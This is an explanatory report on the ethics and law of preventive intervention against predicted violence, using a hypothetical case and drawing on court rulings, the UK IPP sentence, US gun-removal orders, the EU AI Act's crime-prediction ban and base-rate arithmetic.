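# Preventive intervention against predicted harm before a person acts

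## What does it mean to intervene before a person acts?

Preventive intervention is any step that restrains a person, helps them or changes their surroundings to stop a harm that someone predicts they will cause. Examples include hiding a friend's car keys, banning a man from a particular street by court order, and confining someone in a locked ward. Governments have long used some of these measures. People disagree about how far a good forecast can justify intervening when the person has done nothing wrong so far.

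This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. Claire left Martin a few weeks ago, and a forecaster gives a 95% chance that he will kill her within a month. He has never hit or threatened her, he owns no weapon, and as far as anyone can tell he has not decided to do anything. Real cases are rarely this simple. *Intimate partner femicide, understanding perpetrator behaviour* (2026), a review of killings of women by their partners, describes men who react violently to a perceived loss of control, such as a break-up, and who in many cases have abused the woman for years. Martin has no such record, so nobody can detain him for an earlier assault, and the forecast is the only reason to intervene.

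The 95% is the probability that Martin will kill if nobody intervenes or tells him about the forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so with a calibrated forecaster, about 95 in every 100 men like Martin would kill if left alone. The other five are false positives, people the forecaster expects to cause harm who would not have caused it. The base rate is the share of a population that does the predicted thing in a given period. For killings by recently separated men it is tiny, so a 95% forecast would be extraordinary. A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must establish a fact before a court or other decision-maker may act on it.

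### The stages of a harmful act

The phrase "before he acts" is vague because it can refer to any of several stages between being the sort of man who might kill and having killed.

| Stage | In Martin's case | What "before he acts" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | He takes rejection badly and could become violent | Before the idea has occurred to him; the intervention responds to what he is like |
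| Thought | He pictures killing Claire | Before he has decided anything; the picture may appal him |
| Intention | He makes up his mind to do it on Friday | Before any outward step, though deciding is itself something he has done |
| Preparation | He buys a knife and learns when she gets home | Before the killing has begun, but after he has started to act on his decision |
| Attempt | He forces her door, knife in hand | Before the killing is complete; he is already committing a crime |
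| Last act | He strikes | Before the blow lands, if there is time; nothing more depends on his choice |
| Harm | Claire dies | Too late |

Strictly, only a person's disposition, thoughts and intentions come before they act. People often extend "before a person acts" to include preparation, because a preparatory step such as buying a kitchen knife is an ordinary purchase and harms nobody. But preparation is sometimes a crime in itself, well before any attempt. Lucia Zedner, an Oxford criminal lawyer, gives an example in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, which first appeared in 2010. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it, even buying a map or a railway timetable, commits an offence with a maximum sentence of life.

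The sequence helps locate an intervention, but it is a poor guide to how any particular killing unfolds. *Different Scripts, Different Casts*, which breaks incidents of partner violence into steps, found that they follow much the same stages as other crimes, but that what offenders do within those stages varies a good deal. Örmon, Krantz and colleagues, in *Intimate Partner Homicides Perpetrated in West Sweden 2000–2016*, examined 50 court files to learn, among other things, when and why the killer decided to kill, and found blurred borders between the build-up, the killing and the aftermath. Some men presumably go from disposition to last act in a few minutes with little or no preparation, so a rule requiring the authorities to wait for preparation would miss them.

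A forecaster can already be 95% confident that Martin will kill someone while Martin is still at the stage of disposition, with no thought of killing anyone. In ordinary police work, by contrast, detectives mostly learn what a person will do by finding out what he intends and what he has bought. In *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, the philosopher Helen Beebee (2008) suggests that the legal requirement of intention and preparation could be read as reflecting how prosecutors come to have reasonable beliefs about what will happen if they do nothing. She does not endorse this reading, and says only that it has a fair claim to be common sense. If intention matters only as evidence, a forecaster with better evidence has no reason to wait for it. But if Martin is not answerable for anything until he forms an intention, no forecast can replace that intention, however good the forecast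 is.

### Punishing and preventing

If the authorities lock Martin up for a month, whether that counts as punishment depends on their reason, and hardly at all on what he experiences.

Punishment is a response to an offence someone has committed, and it expresses blame for that offence. Preventive detention means locking someone up to prevent future harm, not to punish a past act. Preventive restraint has the same purpose but uses measures short of custody, such as a curfew, an electronic tag or a ban on owning guns. Prepunishment means punishing a person now for an offence they will commit later, and in its pure form it prevents nothing. For example, Martin would serve his sentence in June, be released, and kill Claire in July, having already been punished for killing her.

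No government proposes prepunishment, which means punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. Philosophers discuss it because it tests what people think is wrong with punishing the innocent. As Ryan Lake summarises the debate, Christopher New argued that refusing to punish before the crime is merely a bias about time, and that prepunishment could sometimes be desirable if predictions were good enough. Saul Smilansky then used the idea against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine their choices. He argued in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishing people.

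Beebee points out that Smilansky also counts as prepunishment some cases in which the punishment prevents the crime, which makes punishment harder to distinguish from prevention. If the crime is prevented, the man will never be guilty of it, so it is unclear what he is being punished for. One way to separate the two ideas is to ask what should happen if the danger passes. Suppose Claire moves abroad and the forecast drops to 1%. Martin's preventive detention is then no longer justified, and he should be released. A sentence for murder, even one served in advance, would not have the same reason to end, although the murder would now probably never happen.

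In practice, a measure that officials call preventive can feel exactly like a sentence. Zedner grants that the term "prepunishment" has some merit here because it draws attention to the punitive side of such measures. But a measure can hurt without anyone deserving it, and she objects that the label opens the way to blame and sanction before either is due. She adds that prepunishment denies people the chance to remain innocent. That objection is also relevant to prevention, and its force depends on what respect for choice requires.

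Custody, which physically confines Martin, is only one kind of intervention. Others limit his options, by keeping guns out of his reach or fitting Claire's building with a door he cannot open. An intervention can also act on his mind, through anything from counselling to a drug that removes the impulse. It can control what he knows, by telling him about the forecast or making sure he never learns Claire's new address. Or it can leave him alone and protect Claire with a warning, a guard, or help to move. This last approach is the gentlest for Martin, but Claire may have to give up her home and job because of what he is going to do.

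### Pre-crime

Pre-crime is Zedner's name for a system of justice that aims to act on offences before anyone commits them. Her *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007) contrasts it with the conventional system, in which crime is a harm or a wrong and the authorities respond afterwards. In a pre-crime society, crime is treated as a risk, the authorities act in advance, and companies sell security. She acknowledged that this contrast oversimplifies. McCulloch and Pickering's *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism* (2009) applied the idea to terrorism law, where the shift is easiest to see. Traditional criminal law already made exceptions for some conduct that comes before the finished crime. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Future threat* identifies the main ones as offences such as attempted murder and conspiracy to murder.

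The term "precrime" comes from Philip K. Dick's science fiction story *The Minority Report* (1956), in which a police agency called Precrime uses three mutants, the "precogs", to see a week or two ahead. The agency has cut felonies by 99.8% and keeps a detention camp full of people who, its founder John Anderton admits, "have broken no law". Anderton recognizes that Precrime calls its prisoners culpable while they insist they are innocent, and that nothing can settle the matter because the crimes never take place. Anyone trying to audit a real system would face the same difficulty, because once the police have detained someone, nobody can observe whether that person was a false positive.

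Then a card comes up with Anderton's own name on it. There are three reports about him, and each one after the first takes the previous one into account. In the first, he kills a retired general, Kaplan. In the second, he has read the first report and does not kill him. The third also accounts for what Kaplan means to do with the second report, and in it Anderton kills Kaplan, as he then does. Kaplan tells a crowd that all such knowledge cancels itself out as soon as anyone has it. Anderton answers more carefully that this can happen only to someone who sees the data, which in that society means the police commissioner. A forecast about a man who does not know of it is different from a forecast about a man who does, which is why Martin's 95% has to specify that nobody tells him.

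Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* (2002) keeps the story's Precrime agency but changes its moral. In the film, the precogs foresee only murders, and Anderton decides to arrest the man he is predicted to kill, though the man then dies by his own hand. The film ends with Precrime abolished and its prisoners free, whereas in Dick's story Anderton commits the murder to save the agency. Zedner complains that politicians and the public have adopted Dick's term "precrime" without his doubts, and now talk about future crimes as though they were settled facts. She thinks the term needs a "health warning", since calling something a crime before it has happened assumes what is in dispute.

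Her larger answer was a research project with Andrew Ashworth, another Oxford criminal lawyer, which ran from 2010 to 2013. Scholars had written at length about what justifies and limits punishment, but very little about coercive prevention outside terrorism, although states were using a great deal of it. According to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* page, the main aim was to work out principles to guide and limit coercive preventive techniques, and one question was whether the protections that surround criminal law should also apply to preventive powers. The page describes a paradox in which governments justify these powers in the name of security, yet the powers erode an older kind of security, that of the individual against the state. It also quotes the opposing view of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, who held preventive justice "preferable in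 all respects to punishing justice".

The project produced a book of essays, *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, in 2013. Walen (2013) remarked in a review that the book does not contain the promised account of principles. Ashworth and Zedner's own book, *Preventive Justice*, followed in 2014 and ends with a list of principles. The list reflects a tension between the state's duty to protect people from harm and its duty to respect the rights of the individual concerned. Ashworth and Zedner worry that the duty to protect usually takes priority.

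A *Book review* (2015) of *Preventive Justice* questions how new any of this is, noting that English law has long had possession offences and the power to bind a person over, that is, to make them promise to keep the peace because a court expects trouble. The book itself traces prevention back to the beginnings of the modern state, so the change Zedner called pre-crime looks like one of degree. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, raises a deeper objection, that the project in essence extends principles made for punishment to prevention without looking hard enough at why prevention seems legitimate to liberal societies. That is a fair worry in Martin's case. If restraining him is a kind of punishment, proof beyond reasonable doubt is the obvious requirement. If it is closer to quarantine, which makes no accusation, that standard needs a separate argument. Carvalho still thinks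 the principles valuable, and his objection shows that the limits on prevention need their own defence, not that they should be weaker.

### The hypothetical superintelligence

Ashworth and Zedner wrote about human institutions, which predict badly and move slowly. Here, a superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms every human at all intellectual work, including predicting what people will do. Four things would change if a superintelligence made the predictions.

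The machine would be far more accurate than any court or police force, and its probabilities would be calibrated. It could watch constantly, whereas a psychiatrist sees a man for an hour and a detective reads a file. It could revise its forecast while Martin is still crossing the street. It could therefore intervene later than people can. People have to act early, when there is the least evidence, because a hearing takes days to arrange and a patrol car takes minutes to arrive. A machine that controls the lock on Claire's front door can wait until Martin is standing outside it.

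All four are assumptions made for the sake of argument, and speed is the smallest of them. The accuracy is purely hypothetical, because no existing instrument comes near 95% when predicting whether one named man will kill someone in a given month. Late intervention requires physical reach, through locks, vehicles or people close by, as well as fast thinking. Constant observation depends partly on what a society is willing to allow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the case for something similar. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) traces civilisation's exposure to dangerous inventions partly to the lack of any capacity to block individuals' actions with extremely high reliability. He is worried about the destruction of civilisation, and an argument on that scale does not automatically apply to one murder. Constant observation also harms people who will never hurt anybody, because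 the machine must watch them too in order to find Martin.

The last stipulation is that the machine is benevolent. It aims at what is good for people, including Martin, it has no interests of its own to advance, and nobody has taken control of it to advance theirs. This is a very large assumption, but it isolates the question of whether an accurate forecast, used with good intentions, is enough to justify interfering with Martin. If the forecaster were corrupt or mistaken, it would be easy to say what is wrong with detaining him, and the answer would have little to do with forecasting.

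The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that, for safety's sake, powerful machines should be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They separate the problem of making such machines from the problem of living with them. Assuming that the machines are benevolent solves the first problem but not the second, because people who hand themselves over to good moral guardians may still lose their autonomy and end up in what Price and Vold call "a well-curated moral zoo". They do not think every such loss is bad, since nobody should miss the freedom to keep slaves. Martin's freedom to kill Claire seems like another that nobody should miss. But he has not tried to use it, and a month in a cell would also take away many of his other freedoms.

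## When does the law already restrain people for what they might do?

On the facts given so far, no court in England or the United States could lawfully lock Martin up for a month. Long preventive detention in both countries requires a criminal charge, a conviction or a doctor's finding of mental illness, and Martin has none of these. Shorter or lighter measures require less, and American judges can take a person's guns away without any of the three.

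The powers also differ in how sure the decision-maker must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court described three standards of proof. In an ordinary lawsuit about money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, when someone stands to lose more than money, for instance in deportation cases. None of the three has an official percentage. The Court said the standards divide the risk of error. The two sides in a lawsuit share it about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes almost all of it.

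| Power | Trigger | Who decides, and how sure they must be | Length and review | Earlier act needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pretrial detention | A serious federal charge, and a danger that no bail condition can contain | Judge; clear and convincing evidence of danger | Until trial, within statutory time limits; immediate appeal | An alleged one |
| US civil commitment | Mental illness, and danger to self or others | Judge or jury; clear and convincing evidence | Can be indefinite; reviews vary by state | Not under the Constitution, though some states ask for a recent act or threat |
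| Kansas commitment of sexual offenders | A charge or conviction for sexual violence, and an abnormality that makes more of it likely | Judge or jury; beyond a reasonable doubt | Indefinite; court review every year | Yes |
| German preventive detention | Conviction for a serious offence, usually after earlier ones, and a propensity to commit more | Criminal court, after hearing an expert | Indefinite; court review every year, and every nine months after ten years | Yes |
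| English imprisonment for public protection (abolished 2012) | Conviction for a listed violent or sexual offence, and a "significant risk" of serious harm | Sentencing judge, on the judge's own assessment of risk | A minimum term, then until the Parole Board agrees to release | Yes |
| UK terrorism prevention measures | Involvement in terrorism-related activity | Home Secretary, on reasonable belief, with a court's permission | One year, renewable up to five; court review | Yes, but nobody has to prove a crime |
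| US extreme risk protection orders | Danger of injuring someone with a gun | Judge; often clear and convincing evidence for the longer order | Days or weeks at first, then usually up to a year; renewable | No |

### Detention before trial

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets federal judges hold defendants until trial because they are dangerous, not only because they might flee. Two years later, prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, one of his captains. An appeals court found this use of the Act unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987).

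Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, first argued that the detention was not punishment, because Congress meant it to manage a danger and it did not go too far for that purpose. The Act covered only the most serious crimes, gave the defendant a prompt hearing with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses, and required the judge to give written reasons. A separate statute limited the wait for trial. Rehnquist then argued that public safety can outweigh one person's liberty, as in wartime, when the government may hold people it believes to be dangerous. He also repeated a line from an earlier case about juveniles, that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct".

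The ruling is limited in scope. Salerno had challenged the Act as a whole, so the government only had to show that the Act could be valid for some defendants. The majority also declined to say when a long detention would become punishment.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the Act lets a judge jail someone who is legally innocent because of crimes that may have nothing to do with the charge. He asked what should happen if a jury then acquits a defendant whom a judge has found dangerous. The defendant goes free, although the evidence of danger may be as strong as it was the day before. This is a difficulty for the majority, because if danger justified the detention, an acquittal on some other matter should not end it. The charge must therefore help justify detention in some way besides helping to predict what the defendant will do.

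### Mental illness and loss of control

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He had often threatened his parents and assaulted people in hospital. He accepted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

The US Supreme Court chose the middle standard. It reasoned that a preponderance of the evidence would make it too easy to commit someone for a few odd episodes, and that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court added that doctors and relatives can notice and correct a mistaken commitment, and that a seriously ill person gains little from being left alone.

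These reasons do not apply well to Martin. He is not ill, so restraining him would not get him needed treatment. And if courts accept weaker proof partly because psychiatrists cannot provide stronger proof, then better forecasts remove one reason for accepting it and favor a stricter standard.

A proven criminal act can lower the standard of proof for confining someone. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to commit a defendant indefinitely after a successful insanity defence. Jones had tried to steal a jacket, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. The justices reasoned that someone who has committed a crime is unlikely to be confined for harmless eccentricity.

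But danger alone is not enough to justify confinement, even after a person has acted. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the same court considered a man whom the state had committed to a psychiatric hospital after an insanity verdict. His psychosis had passed, but doctors thought he had an antisocial personality and would not vouch that he was safe to release. By five votes to four, the justices held that Louisiana could not keep him there on that basis. They worried that the state's argument would also justify holding any convict with a personality disorder after his sentence ended.

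Some sexual offenders finish their prison terms still very likely to offend again, but are not mentally ill in the ordinary sense. To close this gap, Kansas passed a law in 1994 allowing courts to commit them if a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder made further sexual violence likely. The first person committed under it was Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children repeatedly since 1955 and told the jury that the only sure way to stop himself was "to die".

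In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld the law, again by five votes to four. The majority held that the commitment was not a second punishment. It was not retribution, because the state used his past crimes only as evidence of what he might do, and it was not deterrence, because a man who cannot control himself is unlikely to respond to threats. He could also leave as soon as he was safe, and the state could not hold him for more than a year without a new proceeding. The Court thus treated his crimes as Beebee suggested one could treat intention and preparation, as a source of reasonable beliefs about the future. The state still could not do without them, because the law required a charge or conviction.

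Five years later, Kansas wanted to commit Michael Crane, who had exposed himself to two women and threatened one of them with rape. The state's own experts agreed that he could control his behaviour. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", though not a total lack of control. A diagnosis alone would not be enough to distinguish Crane from ordinary repeat offenders. The justices cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder.

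Justice Antonin Scalia thought this distinction made no sense. A man with "a will of steel" who wrongly believes that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is dangerous, he wrote, whether or not he can control himself. That seems right as a point about danger, but the majority was trying to say who belongs in the criminal courts. A responsible person, who can understand reasons and act on them, should be punished for what he does and otherwise be free. But Kansas put Hendricks through both systems, treating him as responsible enough to serve nearly ten years for his crimes and then as too impaired to release.

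### Detention after the sentence

Germany's form of preventive detention, *Sicherungsverwahrung*, dates from a 1933 law against habitual criminals. A criminal court orders it on top of a prison sentence, and it starts when the sentence ends. Until 1998, a first period could last no more than ten years. The legislature then removed the limit, including for people already detained.

One of them, known as M., had been convicted of attempted murder and robbery in 1986. His ten years ended in 2001, but Germany kept him in detention. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5 of the Convention lists the only grounds on which a state may detain anyone. They include conviction by a court, "unsound mind", and cases where detention is "reasonably considered necessary to prevent his committing an offence".

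In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the court found that none of these grounds justified detaining M. beyond ten years. His conviction did not, because ten years was the most preventive detention the judges could order when they sentenced him, and he was still detained only because the legislature had since changed the law. Preventing crime did not justify it either, because the state feared offences in general and could not identify a particular victim, time or place. The court also found that the detention was a penalty, whatever German law called it, because Germany held people like M. in ordinary prisons, in conditions much like those of other prisoners. The state therefore could not extend it retrospectively.

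The American majority treated Hendricks's crimes as evidence, whereas the Strasbourg court requires the conviction itself to be the reason for the detention. A more accurate prediction of what M. would do would not have supplied the missing connection between his conviction and his detention.

The German constitutional court struck down the whole scheme in 2011 because it was too much like imprisonment. A new law took effect in 2013, requiring separate buildings and intensive therapy. The Strasbourg court considered detention under this law in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018). At 19, Daniel Ilnseher had strangled a woman who was out jogging, and a court ordered preventive detention only after he had served his ten-year sentence. The Strasbourg judges nevertheless found no violation. By then he was in a specialised centre offering treatment for sexual sadism, so they accepted that Germany was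 holding him as a person of unsound mind and that his detention was no longer a penalty. His diagnosis and the new regime made the detention lawful, although it otherwise closely resembled M.'s.

England introduced a broader measure in 2005, when judges gained the power to impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people convicted of any of a long list of violent and sexual offences. Prisoners served a minimum term as punishment, then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protecting from them. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, puts the number who received the sentence at 8,711. Parliament abolished it in 2012, but not for those already serving it.

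According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), 6,078 IPP prisoners were waiting for a first release in June 2012. On 30 September 2026, there were still 832. That figure leaves out people who had been released and then returned to prison. The prisons minister, James Timpson, wrote in a letter published by Beyond the Vote (2026) that 2,329 people were in prison on the sentence in March 2026, including 1,433 who had been recalled. Recall also rests on a prediction. *Prisoners* (Richards, 2026), a parliamentary answer for the Ministry of Justice, explains that probation officers recall someone when they judge that the risk has risen too far to manage in the community, and when the person's behaviour resembles their behaviour around the original offence.

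Every IPP prisoner had committed a crime, but for many the crime accounts for only a small part of the time served. In August 2026, the Court of Appeal freed Niki Dean Haycock, whose offences had never qualified for the sentence. Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, reports that Haycock spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence. The Parole Board considers whether a prisoner is still dangerous, so its hearings were a poor way to discover that he should never have received the sentence.

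Another weakness of the hearings was that prisoners had to show they had changed, often by completing a course that their prison did not offer. The Strasbourg court held in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012) that detaining people past their minimum terms without access to such courses was arbitrary. The Howard League's *Ending the detention of people on IPP sentences* (2025) records that David Blunkett, the home secretary who introduced IPP, later called it the "biggest regret" of his time in government.

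Reform has mostly helped people who are already out of prison. According to a ministerial letter published by the UK Parliament, a 2024 Act cut the number of people serving IPP sentences in the community by around 65%. Since June 2026, people on IPP licences have waited two years instead of three for a review that can end their supervision, according to the Howard League's *Terminating your IPP licence*. The government rejected a proposal that would have done more for those never released. According to the Prison Reform Trust, it would have allowed the Parole Board to direct a prisoner's release on a specified future date. In August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to end the "injustice" of IPP sentences during the current Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) added that the work would take time and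 had to balance fairness with public safety.

### Restraint without custody

The UK's terrorism prevention and investigation measures, which date from 2011, are among the most restrictive forms of preventive restraint. The Home Secretary can require someone to sleep at a particular address, possibly in another town, to wear a tag, and to limit their contacts, phones and bank accounts. Breaching a measure is a crime. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person is or has been involved in terrorism-related activity, which includes encouraging or helping others, and must consider the measures necessary to protect the public. Except in urgent cases, the Home Secretary needs a High Court judge's permission first, but the judge can refuse only if the decision is "obviously flawed". A court then reviews the decision more fully.

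Parliament loosened the limits on these measures in 2021. From 2015 until then, the Home Secretary had to find involvement more likely than not, and the measures could last at most two years. They can now last up to five years, without the conduct behind them being proved in a criminal court.

Measures against domestic violence would not apply to Martin because he has not been abusive, although they look closer to his case. Under England's Domestic Abuse Act 2021, a court can order a man to stay away from a former partner if it finds, on the balance of probabilities, that he has been abusive and that the order is necessary.

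Extreme risk protection orders bar people from having or buying guns, and they don't require an offence. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and more than twenty US states now have one. The police, and in many states relatives, ask a civil court for the order. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the person it would restrain, and then holds a hearing to decide whether to impose a longer one, usually for up to a year. The judge does not need to find that the person is mentally ill. But the evidence nearly always includes something the person has said or done, such as a threat, so these orders seldom rest on prediction alone.

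The best evidence that extreme risk protection orders work concerns suicide. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson et al., 2024) estimated that about one suicide was prevented for every 17 orders. The researchers counted the suicides that still occurred among people subject to orders, then used the known lethality of different methods to estimate how many more people would have died if they had had guns. The result depends on that modelling, but if it is roughly right, courts disarm about 17 people for each life saved. Many Americans evidently accept that ratio when the restriction is a year without guns.

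Researchers know much less about violence against other people, which is what matters for Claire. April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) found that about 10% of 6,787 petitions in six states followed a threat to kill at least three people. Nobody can tell how many of those threats were serious. Veronica Pear and colleagues (2022) compared San Diego County, an early and heavy user of the orders, with a statistical stand-in built from other California counties. They detected no drop in firearm violence, but the county had issued only a few hundred orders for more than three million people, so a real effect could easily have been too small to see.

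The constitutional case for extreme risk protection orders is stronger since *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), although the Supreme Court did not rule on those orders. The Court upheld a federal ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic violence restraining orders, reasoning that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. Such a finding still requires evidence that a judge can examine.

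### The European ban on predicting offences from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, explains when the ban applies under the European Commission's guidelines. Someone must be selling, deploying or using an AI system that assesses the risk of an individual committing a criminal offence, and the assessment must rest solely on profiling that individual or judging their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their likely behaviour. The Act's stated reason for the ban is that people should be judged on what they actually do.

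The word "solely" limits the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The guidelines give the example of software that flags suspicious behaviour in a crowd when someone appears to be preparing a crime, provided a human meaningfully assesses the alert. Other information can also take a system outside the ban, but only if it is real, substantial and meaningful, so adding a token fact to a personality score is not enough.

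The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban does not cover forecasts about places, predictions of administrative offences, or most risk assessments of companies. It can cover private bodies that act for the police or screen people under a legal duty, such as banks looking for money launderers. Systems used only for national security fall outside the Act, but the guidelines do not define the boundary between national security and law enforcement.

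The ban in Article 5(1)(d) has applied since 2 February 2025, and penalties for breaking it since August of that year. Crime-prediction systems outside the ban generally count as "high-risk", which makes them subject to duties such as human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, but did not propose changing the ban.

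The article makes no exception for accurate forecasts. If a French police force used the forecaster to infer from Martin's temperament and recent separation that he would kill Claire, it would be breaking the law even if the forecast were a calibrated 95%. The force would be more likely to be acting lawfully once he had bought a knife and begun waiting outside her building, because an officer would then have facts connected to a crime to assess, and not only Martin's disposition.

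### How far the pattern holds

*A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* (2022) rejects the dominant Anglo-American approach, which it describes as "mad or bad". Under that approach, the state can detain people for a long time to prevent harm only if they have committed a crime or have a disorder that impairs them. It can impose only short or light measures on anyone else before they act. Most of the cases above fit this approach.

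Pretrial detention fits this pattern awkwardly, because a charge is only an accusation and the wait for trial can be long. Light measures don't always rest on prediction alone, as the English domestic abuse orders show. The IPP sentence met the requirement of a past act but defeated much of its purpose, because after a single qualifying conviction, predictions determined how long the state held the person.

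Police can sometimes hold people briefly because of a predicted offence. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police in Copenhagen could hold football supporters for about eight hours to stop a brawl. The expected offence was specific, and the police released the men once the danger had passed. In Bavaria, a judge can authorise up to a month of preventive police custody to stop an imminent offence, and can extend it to two months in total. In 2022, courts in Munich used this power to hold climate protesters for 30 days after they had glued themselves to a road and said they would do it again. Martin has not done or announced anything, and a killing some time in the next month is hard to call imminent.

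Quarantine can confine responsible adults for much longer, through no fault of their own. New York isolated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms, for a total of about 26 years. But health officials had laboratory evidence of her infection, and she could infect people without deciding to, whereas the forecast about Martin concerns a choice.

The clearest exceptions come from governments that believe they are under threat. During the Second World War, the United States interned around 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, without charges or any individual finding of danger. Congress apologised in 1988. India has a permanent power of this kind under its National Security Act of 1980, which lets officials detain a person for up to a year without charge or trial to prevent them from endangering public order or the security of the state. An advisory board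 reviews the case, but the detainee has no right to a lawyer at the review.

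## How well can harm by a particular person be predicted?

All these powers rest on a forecast by a judge, a psychiatrist or a home secretary. Forecasts of common behaviour can be fairly good, but killing is so rare that even an excellent test would mostly pick out people who would never kill anyone.

### The arithmetic of rare acts

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 will kill somebody in the coming year. A test gives the right answer for 99% of future killers and for 99% of everyone else, and the police run it on a million people. A hundred of them will kill, and the test catches 99 of those. The other 999,900 will not, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,999 people. The police end up with a list of 10,098 people, fewer than 1 in 100 of whom will kill.

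If anything, the example makes the test look better than it is. England and Wales record fewer than ten homicides a year per million people, so a group in which 1 in 10,000 will kill is more than ten times as dangerous as the general public.

For 90% of its flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only 11 people for every 99 future killers it identified. That is about 1 in 90,000 people who would not kill, whereas the test as described wrongly flags 1 in 100.

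The same sum is easier to apply to one man as odds. Before anyone looks at the evidence about him, the odds that he will kill are 1 to 9,999. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among future killers than among other people:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A flag from the 99% test has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it brings the odds to about 1 to 101. Martin's 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds from the same starting point would take evidence about 190,000 times more common among future killers than among everyone else. A forecaster could reach that figure with about 18 facts that are each twice as common among future killers, but only if the facts were independent. Martin being angry and Martin sounding angry on the phone, for example, are not independent,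 so together they count for little more than one fact.

The obvious way to improve the list is to test only people who are already at high risk. The 99% test does much better as the base rate rises:

| Share of the group who will do it | Correct flags per million people | False positives per million people | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
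| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Testing only known abusers would help less than one might hope in predicting killings by partners. A history of violence between the couple precedes 67% to 75% of these killings, according to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review of killers who reveal their intentions beforehand. But far fewer than 1% of cases of partner violence end in a death, so even with this imaginary test, police would still be wrong about most of the people they flagged. They would also miss every killer without a history of abuse, including Martin.

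A killing seems more predictable in hindsight than it was. An inquiry can usually find warning signs, such as a separation or a missed appointment, but it does not look at the thousands of people who showed the same signs and hurt nobody. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* notes that NHS England gives no guidance on how to decide whether a killing by a patient was predictable.

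### What risk tools have achieved

The best-known early evidence came from a 1966 US Supreme Court ruling in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ran out. The ruling forced the state to move 967 patients, supposedly among its most dangerous, from high-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. They had been locked up for an average of 14 years. The sociologist Henry Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20% of them assaulted anyone over the next four and a half years, even counting attacks that caused no injury. The state had sent just 24 back to secure hospitals by 1970.

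The Baxstrom patients were held in ordinary hospitals at first, so the 20% partly reflects how well those hospitals contained them. Many were also middle-aged by then. But the results were similar for a sample of 98 patients whom the hospitals later released into the community, of whom 14 became violent. A rule of detaining those who were under 50 and had a serious criminal record would have selected 11 of the 14, along with 25 patients who did nothing violent. Counting the 3 violent patients it missed, the rule would have made 28 mistakes, twice as many as predicting that nobody would be violent.

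Steadman and Joseph Cocozza then tested psychiatrists' predictions more directly. They followed defendants in New York whom courts had found unfit to stand trial, and compared those whom two psychiatrists had called dangerous with the rest. Among those later released, police arrested 14% of the "dangerous" group and 16% of the other group for a violent crime within the three-year follow-up.

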